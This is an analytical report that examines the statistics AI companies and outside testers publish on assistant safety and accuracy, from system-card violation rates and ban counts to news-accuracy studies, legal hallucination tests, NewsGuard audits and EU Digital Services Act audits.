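OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a way to estimate rates of harmful output before a model's release. OpenAI took de-identified conversations that broadly represented recent traffic, removed the older model's last reply and had the new model write a replacement. Software then labeled the new replies. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, or about one violation in 2,100 outputs. It expected a lower violation rate in the real product, where other safeguards apply.

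The four decimal places suggest more certainty than such a method can give. If OpenAI had drawn 100,000 conversations purely at random and found 47 violations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.035% to 0.06%. It would need roughly seven billion conversations to determine the fourth decimal place. OpenAI doesn't give the sample size or the labeling software's error rate in its description of the method, but it does warn that traffic changes over time and that it can't perfectly recreate real conversation conditions.

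OpenAI called this a pilot and used it mainly to catch large declines. The method is good enough for that purpose, and it is a better basis for public reporting than a set of hard prompts. But only OpenAI has the conversations, so no outsider can repeat the estimate. The disallowed content section of OpenAI's August 2026 card reports results only for hard prompts.

### Counts of bans, reports and legal requests

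Anthropic's Transparency Hub resembles a social media transparency report. Its *System Trust and Reporting* page reports that Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026. Users appealed 398,000 times, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans.

Anthropic doesn't give the total number of accounts alongside its ban figures, so readers can't tell whether it banned one account in ten or one in a thousand. Reversals amount to 0.4% of all bans and 11% of appeals, which allows a rough estimate of wrongful bans. If Anthropic's reviewers decided the appeals correctly, the share of bans that were wrongful probably lies between those two figures, because people who deserved their ban are less likely to appeal.

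Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the same months of 2025, so the number grew more than sixteenfold in a year. That could mean more abuse, better detection or more users. In 2025 the page listed only usage policy violations as grounds for a ban, but the 2026 version adds violations of the terms of service and the supported regions policy. If many of the new bans were for connecting from unsupported countries, the increase is a poor measure of harmful use.

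Anthropic also reported 15,079 cases of suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports. Anthropic divides the cases into three groups, of 12,614, 2,018 and 193. These add up to 14,825, which is 254 fewer than the total, and the page has no explanation for the gap. There may be an innocent reason, such as a small fourth category. NCMEC could check the total against its own records, much as a ministry could check Google's count of the requests the ministry had sent.

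OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has similar counts for the same six months: 126,597 reports to NCMEC and 794 government requests for user data. Neither company's counts show how often its assistant gives a wrong or dangerous answer.

Both companies also publish reports under the DSA, using the common EU template. OpenAI filed numbers and written explanations for 2025 on services including a help forum and the video generator Sora 1. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers actions against accounts and the blocking of web addresses with illegal or forbidden content. The outside company that supplies Claude's search results does some of the blocking. Since the template was built for content moderation, a wrong drug dose would normally not appear in either report. The potential audience is large. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page reports an average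 of about 185.6 million monthly ChatGPT search users in the EU over the six months to September 2026.

The OECD hosts the reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative with a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Companies answer a standard questionnaire about how they manage risk. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) consists largely of process claims. OpenAI lists "frequency of flagged outputs" among the metrics it uses but doesn't give the frequency. It answers only "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks. Standard questions make it easier to compare companies' descriptions of their work, but an outsider can't test an answer like that. The OECD has since invited companies to pilot a second version of the framework.

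| Publication | Real use or laboratory? | Method and denominator | Can an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards, difficult prompts | Laboratory, often with prompts taken from real conversations | Method in outline; share of a chosen prompt set | Only where the prompts and the model are available |
| GPT-5.4 card, representative prompts | Real conversations with newly generated replies | Method in outline; share of all the model's outputs | No |
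| Safety evaluations hub, as of May 2025 | Laboratory | Tests described; share of test questions | Partly, where the test is public |
| Anthropic's Transparency Hub | Real enforcement | Counts without total accounts | No, though NCMEC can check the reports it receives |
| DSA reports | Real content moderation | Standard EU categories; mostly counts | No |
| OpenAI's Hiroshima Process report | Description of company practices | Few figures | No |

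### OpenAI's figures on suicidal thoughts and psychosis

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis, which only the company could know. It estimated that around 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, around 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and around 0.15% seem unusually attached to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. For every 100 million weekly users, 0.15% is 150,000 people.

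To produce the figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing such conversations and how ChatGPT should respond, and asked outside clinicians to review its definitions. It then used a detection system to search real traffic for matching conversations. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the wider project by writing ideal responses, rating ChatGPT's answers or giving advice.

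OpenAI explains in a footnote why the estimates are fragile. A detector that catches a useful share of rare conversations will also raise some false alarms. Suppose a million people use an assistant in one week and 1,500 of them, or 0.15%, write about suicidal plans. If a detector finds 1,200 of these people and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, or about 1,000 people, it flags 0.22% of users in total. If it wrongly flags one in a hundred instead, the total rises to 1.1%, more than seven times the true share.

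A company can correct for this by having people read some of the flagged and unflagged conversations. OpenAI doesn't say in the post whether it did so, and it doesn't give the detector's false alarm rate or the share of cases it misses. Readers therefore can't calculate a margin of error for 0.07% or 0.15%.

OpenAI's 0.15% figure covers users with *explicit* signs of suicidal planning or intent. Its figure for messages, 0.05%, also includes *implicit* signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Dividing one by the other to get messages per user would mix the two definitions.

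OpenAI also claimed that a recent update to GPT-5 had made ChatGPT's responses much better, and it offered three kinds of evidence.

| Topic | Estimated fall in inadequate responses in real use | Compliance on a difficult test, previous GPT-5 to new GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, new GPT-5 against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% fewer undesired responses |
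| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% fewer |

The rise from 27% to 92% comes from more than 1,000 difficult conversations that software graded against OpenAI's own guides. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built its new mental health tests around cases that its existing models handled imperfectly, so the older model's 27% was low partly by design. Neither figure measures how often ChatGPT mishandles such conversations in everyday use.

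The first column of the table describes real use, but it gives only relative reductions, as do the percentages in OpenAI's August 2026 announcement. OpenAI published none of the starting rates.

For the third column, clinicians rated more than 1,800 responses. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI called "fair" reliability. Two people who each approved 70% of responses at random would still agree 58% of the time, so the clinicians' agreement is weaker than it sounds. If clinicians disagree about roughly a quarter of the answers, the 92% from the automated test depends a good deal on whose judgment the software imitates. The clinicians also compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the previous GPT-5, so the three sets of results can't be combined.

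Nevertheless, the new model scored better on all three topics by all three methods, which is reasonable evidence that the update helped. These results are much weaker evidence of how often ChatGPT still responded badly to someone in crisis.

Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, made a different criticism in a New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next as *Moral hazard*. On 14 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that the company had "mitigated" ChatGPT's mental health problems and would allow erotic content for verified adults. Adler wanted OpenAI to prove that it had mitigated the problems. He considered the new statistics a small step, but noted that OpenAI had left out earlier figures that would show whether things had improved. He asked for regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit already do for other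 safety data.

OpenAI had compared its models' responses over time, so Adler's objection applies mainly to the shares of users. Those shares would be hard to interpret even with earlier figures for comparison. If the 0.07% figure rose to 0.10%, ChatGPT might be making more people ill, or more people who were already ill might be turning to it. If OpenAI published the shares regularly, outsiders could at least see any sudden jump after a new model came out and ask for an explanation.

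Three former US consumer protection officials, writing for Georgetown Law (2025), asked why OpenAI had chosen these categories and left out others, such as substance abuse. They objected that OpenAI hadn't described its detection method in detail or promised to update the numbers on a schedule. They also questioned how independent the clinicians were and whether their evaluations would become public. They argued that occasional blog posts with "single snapshots based on self-selected metrics" aren't enough.

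The former officials wanted independent audits, published complaint statistics and real-time disclosure of safety data, among other things. Real-time figures on events this rare would fluctuate by chance and might not be very informative, so Adler's quarterly schedule seems more practical. Under either schedule, a company can repeat the same measurement error, a problem that an audit would address.

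As promised, OpenAI made emotional reliance and mental health emergencies part of its standard testing. By March 2026, it was reporting results from simulated conversations in which an AI model plays a difficult user and reacts to each reply. It also began to check every reply in these conversations rather than only the last one. The new tests are probably more realistic, but their scores can't be compared with the 92% from October. OpenAI had warned in the original post that this might happen. It didn't update the 0.07% or the 0.15% in the mental health sections of its March and August 2026 cards.

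### Scoring companies on disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual project by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities, measures how much AI companies disclose. It scores each company out of 100, with one point for each item on which the company has published enough information. The items cover what goes into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use.

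Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition of the index. They asked the companies to submit reports on their own practices. Seven of the 13 did, and the researchers themselves gathered information on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the first edition's 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

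The fall from 58 to 41 overstates how much companies' behavior changed. Wan and colleagues revised the 100 items for 2025 and scored several companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The revised items could lower a company's score even if it disclosed as much as before.

There is still good evidence of a real decline. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not, although it remained one of the highest scorers. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

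The details are more useful than the totals for checking an assurance claim. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models and what effects that use has. They published many test results, but often with too little detail for anyone to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has seen the questions in training can score well by remembering the answers.

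The index can't show whether the disclosed information is true. A company that publishes an error rate of 2% can earn the same credit whether the real rate is 2% or 20%, as long as it describes the figure in enough detail. The score also partly reflects effort. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they prepared their own reports and worked with the researchers to improve their disclosures. An auditor can use a high-scoring company's disclosures to find its claims and how it says it tested them, but somebody still has to test the assistant or inspect the records to find out whether the claims are right.

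## Outside tests of assistants in use

Anyone with an account can test an assistant without its maker's help. The tester chooses questions, puts them to the app that customers use, saves the answers, and has graders compare each one with a written standard. In a careful test, two graders also mark some of the same answers separately, because the grades are weak evidence if graders apply the standard differently.

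Graders agree on many answers by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If two graders agreed on 90% of answers and chance would produce 68% agreement, kappa would be (90 − 68) ÷ (100 − 68), or about 0.69.

### The EBU and BBC study of news answers

One of the largest tests of this kind is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, in 14 languages. The organizers chose the questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", without regard to difficulty. 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.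 They also graded 353 answers to local questions, which are not counted in the main figures.

The journalists found at least one significant problem, meaning one that could materially mislead a reader, in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included giving no links at all. Significant inaccuracies affected 20% of answers.

Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, and the other three assistants had one in 30% to 37%. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%. Most of Gemini's problems were with sources. The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, at 18% to 22%.

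The results depended heavily on the choice of questions. Leaving sourcing aside, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. The six questions with the highest rates averaged about 44%, and the six with the lowest averaged about 15%. With the same assistants and graders, a tester who asked only the easiest six would have reported about a third as many problems as one who asked only the hardest six.

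The broadcasters also began each question with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few ordinary users would type. These requests may have caused some of the sourcing faults. In one answer, Gemini listed key factors "according to CBC News" and followed them with five links, none to CBC. The 31% figure therefore applies better to people who ask for a particular outlet than to other users.

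The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters. Each set of grades covered only about 120 answers, but chance alone would normally spread 23 such sets between roughly 36% and 54%. (There were 23 because the Finnish broadcaster graded answers in two languages.) The rest of the variation must come from real differences between languages and countries or from some graders being stricter than others. The EBU thinks both are likely, but it doesn't report how often graders agreed, which would help separate the two.

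Some of the grading was a matter of judgment. ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", while its source suggested that he lacked "preparation". The Spanish broadcaster RTVE called this a very relevant nuance, but another newsroom might have let it pass. Project teams rechecked every problem a journalist had marked as significant. The EBU does not describe a similar search for errors the journalists had missed, so the process was probably better at removing false alarms than at finding real errors. The broadcasters also had a stake in the outcome, because they want more control over how AI companies use their content.

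The companies said little about the results. Reuters's October 2025 report on the study relied on earlier statements in which OpenAI and Microsoft had described false output as a problem they were trying to solve. Perplexity's website advertised 93.9% accuracy for its Deep Research mode, a figure from SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that OpenAI has also used. That figure is compatible with 30% of Perplexity's news answers having a significant problem, because the two tests used different modes, questions and standards.

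The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024, so its own results give some idea of progress. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, which would tend to hide an improvement. But the drop may also be exaggerated, because the second set of questions included fewer fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants.

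In its press release, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Nine months later, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures.

### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

Companies that sell research tools to lawyers have made bolder claims than the makers of general assistants. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations" (a hallucination is false or invented output). Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested such promises in *Hallucination-Free?*, first released in 2024. The products have changed since then, but the dispute over the results is still instructive.

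The researchers wrote 202 legal questions and registered their plan before the test, so they couldn't adjust it to fit the results. Some questions were ordinary research tasks, and others contained a false premise to test whether the tool's answer would point it out. An answer counted as a hallucination if it misstated the law or the facts, or cited a source that didn't support it. Graders agreed on 85% of a relabeled sample (kappa 0.77).

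Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, on about 33%. OpenAI's GPT-4, a general model without a legal database, did so on 43%. A third legal tool, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, also hallucinated on about 17% but gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. A buyer who compared only hallucination rates would have rated it equal to Lexis+ AI, which answered 65% of the questions accurately.

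LexisNexis replied that it had promised only that its *linked citations* would be real, not that its answers would be perfect. The study doesn't contradict that narrower claim, since a link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the sentence that cites it. But a lawyer skimming the advertisement could easily have taken it to mean more.

Thomson Reuters first objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product for such questions. They had tested only Ask Practical Law AI, because the company had refused them access to the Westlaw tool. The company then granted access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters next said that the researchers had included types of question its customers rarely ask, and that its own tests on real customer questions showed about 90% accuracy. That figure could well be right, but outsiders could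 not check it because Thomson Reuters held the customer questions and the grades.

Later tests have depended on the vendors' cooperation. Vals AI, a company that benchmarks AI models, published a comparison of legal research tools in October 2025. ChatGPT and three products from smaller legal technology companies scored between 74% and 78% overall, and a group of lawyers scored 69%. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, so the comparison can't show whether the two market leaders had improved since the Stanford study.

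### NewsGuard's audits of false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims. For the *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), published on 8 June, its analysts tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims from recent news. The web page gives no failure rate, and readers have to fill in a form to get the full report. In the January edition, chatbots repeated false claims just over 28% of the time.

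Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) reports that the analysts test each claim with three prompts. One is neutral, one assumes that the claim is true, and one imitates somebody trying to get around the chatbot's safeguards. With ten claims, that makes only 30 answers per chatbot. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that Gemini's rate of false answers rose from 7% to 17% in a year, which is a rise from two answers to five. Five out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 34%.

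The combined results are steadier, but they depend on how NewsGuard treats chatbots that decline to answer. Its best-known headline is *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). NewsGuard also publishes a "fail rate", which Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, define as the percentage of answers that either contain a false claim or are non-responses. By that measure, the chatbots improved over the same year:

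| Edition | False claim repeated | No response | Claim debunked | Fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 49% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 40% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The chatbots had stopped declining questions. Some of the extra answers were right and some were wrong, so the shares of false answers and debunked claims both rose. For a reader who would otherwise have looked elsewhere, a false answer is probably worse than no answer, and NewsGuard's headline is fair. But a company could use the same data to advertise a falling fail rate by counting declined questions as failures.

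Critics of outside tests mostly object to the prompts. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), examined a NewsGuard finding that chatbots repeated stories from a pro-Kremlin network 33% of the time. In their own test of four chatbots, about 5% of answers repeated this disinformation. They argued that NewsGuard had designed two of every three prompts to draw out falsehoods and had not published the full set.

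NewsGuard has a good reason to include hostile prompts, since propagandists use chatbots too, but averaging the results with those from neutral prompts hides the differences. If a chatbot repeats false claims for 10% of neutral prompts, 25% of leading ones and 70% of hostile ones, the average is 35%, which describes neither a curious reader's experience nor a propagandist's. Reporting the three rates separately would be much more useful. NewsGuard also sells data on false claims to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

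Because the analysts choose new claims for each edition, developers can't prepare by fixing their assistants' answers to last quarter's questions. However, a fall in the fail rate from 35% to 28% may only mean that the new claims were easier to spot. Fail rates also vary by language. In NewsGuard's seven-language test, Sadeghi and colleagues found rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese.

Two tests published within three days of each other in August 2026 show how much the choice of questions can affect a test's headline result. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions that NewsGuard researchers based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had actually shelled. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", and Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign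 propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that six chatbots handled the questions better than four search engines did. But when Full Fact (2026) asked about fake images and false claims circulating online, several models repeated misinformation, even after the charity had published articles about it.

### One try and many tries

Testers usually ask each question once, which can hide unreliable behavior. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

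The gap can be far wider in weaker models. Twelve of the models solved at least 98.5% of the groups when one success was enough, but the least consistent of the twelve solved only 18.6% reliably.

A vendor could truthfully advertise an assistant as 97% accurate even if people who use it all day often get a wrong answer. If the assistant's mistakes are independent of each other, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and 16 in a row right 61% of the time. A pharmacist who asks it 16 questions per shift would get at least one wrong answer in about four shifts out of ten.

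Neither the 97% nor the 86% is an error rate for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five current models had failed it at least once. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception. Google also sells some of the tested models. The researchers released about a fifth of the questions, so outsiders can repeat part of the test. Keeping the rest private makes it harder for developers to train on those questions.

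Full Fact applied the same idea to ordinary chatbots in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive political questions. But some chatbots presented old policies as current, or described a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer one day in seven, a tester who checks on only one day has a six in seven chance of missing it. Full Fact published its questions and model answers, so a vendor can say exactly where it disagrees with a grade.

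### What a black-box test can contradict

Absolute claims are the easiest to refute. For example, a single invented quotation disproves "our assistant never invents quotations". In the EBU study, Perplexity's answer about a strike in Birmingham contained two quotations that the BBC could not find in the cited sources or anywhere else it looked. A claim about a named public test is also fairly easy to check, because an outsider can run the test again.

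A claim about the average over all answers is harder to contradict. Suppose a company claims that fewer than 5% of its assistant's factual answers contain an error, and a fair test finds errors in 20% of news answers. The claim could still be true if most people ask about easier topics. News errors alone would push the total above 5% only if news made up more than a quarter of all factual questions, and only the company knows that share. This is also why Thomson Reuters could respond to a reported 33% hallucination rate by citing 90% accuracy without either side being shown to be wrong.

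Collecting more answers doesn't solve this problem. The EBU's 2,709 answers came from 30 news questions, and even 300,000 answers to those questions wouldn't measure accuracy on tax, cooking or drug doses. If companies published the share of users' questions on each topic, testers could sample every topic and weight the results accordingly. This would give a rough estimate of the real error rate, since questions within a topic also differ in difficulty, but it would be much better than treating the news questions as typical.

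Black-box tests can't show whether a vendor follows the processes it claims to, such as auditing its assistant's answers, because the answers look the same from outside either way. Even when a fault disappears soon after a journalist reports it, that shows only that someone at the vendor reads complaints, not that the vendor runs audits.

### Products that change between tests

The EBU study was partly out of date on the day it appeared. The broadcasters had tested ChatGPT when GPT-4o was its default model, but by 16 October 2025 OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default. Human grading took months, and a vendor can always reply, sometimes correctly, that the current version is better. The EBU wants faster and more frequent tests for this reason.

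Labels can be vague too. NewsGuard lists "ChatGPT-5.2" among the products it tested in both January and May 2026, although OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 in March. Its analysts may have tested the older model on purpose, or someone may have copied the list from the previous edition. A useful test report gives the date, the exact product, the settings and the country for every answer, because companies can change a model without changing its name. (Statistical tests can sometimes detect such a swap.)

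Many researchers test assistants through the developers' programming interface (API), which is quick and lets them keep the model version fixed. But the app that consumers use may add hidden instructions, web search, a memory of earlier chats and safety filters, and it may choose between several models. A model tested through the API without web search could fail to name the current pope, while the app would look it up. Web search doesn't always prevent this error, though. In the EBU study, ChatGPT named Pope Francis as the current pope more than a month after his death, even though it could search the web and cited a source with the right information.

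### Permission to test

OpenAI bans automatic extraction, so testers who follow its terms have to enter each question by hand. This most hinders large tests, which can measure accuracy most precisely. The EBU could collect about 3,000 answers because 22 organizations shared the work, but a lone researcher might manage only 120. If the true error rate is 10%, a random sample of 120 answers has a margin of error of about five percentage points, while a sample of 5,000 has a margin of less than one.

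Researchers who test for dangerous answers, such as instructions for making a weapon, also risk losing their accounts, because the company's software cannot easily distinguish them from people who want to use those answers. In principle, the company could sue them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed a remedy, and more than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

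The legal part of the proposed safe harbor is a promise by companies not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow set rules for reporting flaws. The technical part is a promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts. To keep criminals from posing as researchers, a university or another independent body could approve people in advance, or the company could run a proper appeals process for suspended accounts. Companies already make similar promises to people who look for security holes. But a company that writes its own safe harbor can exclude embarrassing topics or withdraw the protection.

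American researchers also sought an exemption from copyright law for people who bypass technical locks to study AI systems. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend one. It reasoned that the obstacles came mainly from the platforms' own terms and account controls, which an exemption wouldn't remove.

In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from the largest platforms and search engines. Researchers, including those at nonprofits, can get data that is already publicly accessible, such as public posts. Since October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, researchers can also apply to a national regulator for access to internal data. The regulator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organization, is independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure.

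The strictest parts of the DSA will cover ChatGPT's search function from January 2027. The first route will help little there, because hardly any conversations are public. A researcher could use the second to request a random sample of real questions and answers with personal details removed, which black-box testers lack. The request would have to concern a "systemic risk" to the EU, such as harm to elections or public health. Wrong answers about voting rules or vaccines should qualify, but those about car repairs probably wouldn't. OpenAI could ask the regulator to change the request if sharing the data would reveal trade secrets or create a security weakness.

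Social media companies have not always followed these rules. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the DSA, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. Private conversations are far more sensitive than public posts, so the first requests for ChatGPT data are likely to meet more resistance, some of it justified. A regulator could reduce the privacy risk by letting researchers grade the sample on a secure computer and take away only the totals.

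## Yearly audits under the EU Digital Services Act

An auditor working under the DSA can see far more than outside testers, who see only an assistant's answers, or researchers, who get only the internal data a regulator approves. Article 37 requires every very large online platform (VLOP) and very large online search engine (VLOSE) to hire an independent auditor at least once a year and give that auditor access to its data. This requirement will soon apply to ChatGPT's search function. Social media platforms, marketplaces and search engines have published such audits since late 2024, and these show what auditors do and don't check.

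### From appointment to publication

The company chooses and pays its auditor, but Article 37 limits the relationship. The fee can't depend on the result, the auditor can't have sold the company related consulting services in the previous year, and no firm may audit the same service for more than ten years in a row. The auditor also needs expertise in risk management and the technical skill to examine algorithms.

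The audited company must cooperate and hand over all relevant data, including data about its algorithms. It also tells the auditor which internal benchmarks it uses, such as the number of hours it allows for answering a complaint. The Commission's more detailed rules, in Delegated Regulation 2024/436, require the auditor to state its audit criteria for each duty and describe its tests. The evidence must be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but the rules set no specific thresholds.

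For each duty, the auditor can reach a positive conclusion, a positive conclusion with comments, or a negative one. If it lacks the evidence to decide, it issues a disclaimer of opinion. It also gives an overall opinion on the service.

Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures. The company then has a month to write an audit implementation report that describes what it will do or explains why it rejects a recommendation. It publishes the audit report and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit, and may remove confidential passages. The Commission can use an audit as evidence, but makes its own legal findings before imposing a fine.

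In the first round, auditors followed ISAE 3000, the assurance standard that defines limited and reasonable assurance. Its techniques come from financial auditing, as Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, explain. An auditor who wants to know whether a platform answers complaints on time could use all five of them:

- inspection: read the complaints policy, or the time stamps on a sample of complaints
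- observation: watch a moderator handle a complaint
- inquiry: ask the head of the complaints team how it sets priorities
- confirmation: ask a third party, such as the contractor that employs the moderators, to confirm the figures
- re-performance: carry out the procedure independently, for example by recalculating the response times from the raw records

These techniques suit things that rarely change. If a company's rule requiring two signatures for every large payment works in March, it will normally still work in April. But a recommender system, the software that chooses which posts or videos each user sees, keeps learning from new data, so an auditor who checks it in March knows much less about how it will behave in April.

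### Three rounds of opinions

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. KPMG also counted the results of the first two rounds in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Positive conclusions on individual duties | 72% | 79% |
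| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with no conclusion on the main risk duties | 4 | About 4 |

Readers learn little from the overall audit opinion. Nearly every service failed overall, although auditors reached few negative conclusions on individual duties, because one failed duty is normally enough to make the overall opinion negative. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, every 2024 report except Wikipedia's contained a negative conclusion. In 2025 only the adult site Stripchat got a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat got a positive one with comments. EY gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open. X was in a similarly awkward position, but its auditor issued a negative overall opinion without a negative conclusion on any single duty.

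KPMG's three percentages for each year add up to 100, so they appear to leave out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. Negative conclusions could therefore fall, as they did from 11% to 6%, without platforms complying any better. For example, if an auditor finds 10 failures among 100 duties one year and declines to judge five of those failures the next, the negative share drops from 10% to about 5%. Some of the improvement may be real, since platforms had a year to fix their paperwork, but four services were also new to the 2025 figures.

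In 2025, 43% of auditors' conclusions were negative on the duty to tell people promptly what the platform decided about content they reported and how they can contest the decision. On the basic duty to publish transparency reports, 22% were negative, and auditors found reports that didn't match the company's internal data or lacked error rates for automated tools. Some platforms had sent duplicate entries to the Commission's public database of moderation decisions, or had failed to send entries at all. Outsiders had found inconsistencies in that database by comparing published figures, but an auditor can trace them to their source.

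The third round began to appear in late 2026. Its wider scope includes the EU's code of conduct on disinformation for companies that signed it. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the documents on 1 December, before companies had published all of them, so there is no full count of negative opinions or disclaimers.

### Facebook's definitions as the standard

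In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel criticizes the first round's audit criteria, amount of testing, treatment of risk assessments, and treatment of algorithms. He also criticizes the auditors for skipping some duties. His main examples are EY's audits of Facebook and YouTube.

The most serious criticism concerns the audit criteria, because an audit is only as good as the criteria it applies. In its Facebook audit, EY generally copied the text of the law as its criterion and added Meta's own definition of any vague term, if Meta had one. EY's contract ruled out "opinions of legal interpretation", and its report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

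For example, platforms must tell users the result of a complaint without undue delay. Facebook defined this as 72 hours. That seems reasonable, but if Facebook had chosen 30 days and always met its deadline, an auditor using this method would have reached the same conclusion. EY also accepted Meta's definitions when it checked the company's enforcement figures in 2022, but in that case it was assessing Meta's own metrics. Article 37 requires the auditor to assess compliance with the law.

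The method can miss faults that an ordinary user would notice. Very large platforms must offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Nonprofit groups complained that on Facebook and Instagram the choice doesn't stay selected. EY didn't mention this as a problem, and its criteria didn't require the choice to last.

The problem is partly due to the Commission's rules, which require auditors to base their criteria on information from the company, including its benchmarks. Holznagel reads this as permission to use compatible metrics without adopting the company's reading of the law. That is the better interpretation, because otherwise a company could make itself compliant by writing easier definitions. However, auditors would then disagree about what the law means, so two platforms with identical practices might get different results. Holznagel accepts this and thinks competing interpretations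 would help to settle what the duties require.

EY's description of its testing was also thin. To check that Facebook confirms receipt of reports about illegal content, EY "inspected a submission" and found that a confirmation went out. If Facebook failed to confirm one report in five, a single test would pass 80% of the time, but 30 tests would all pass only about once in 800 tries. Holznagel points out that evaluators of an earlier German law on platforms had submitted notices in bulk and tracked the responses.

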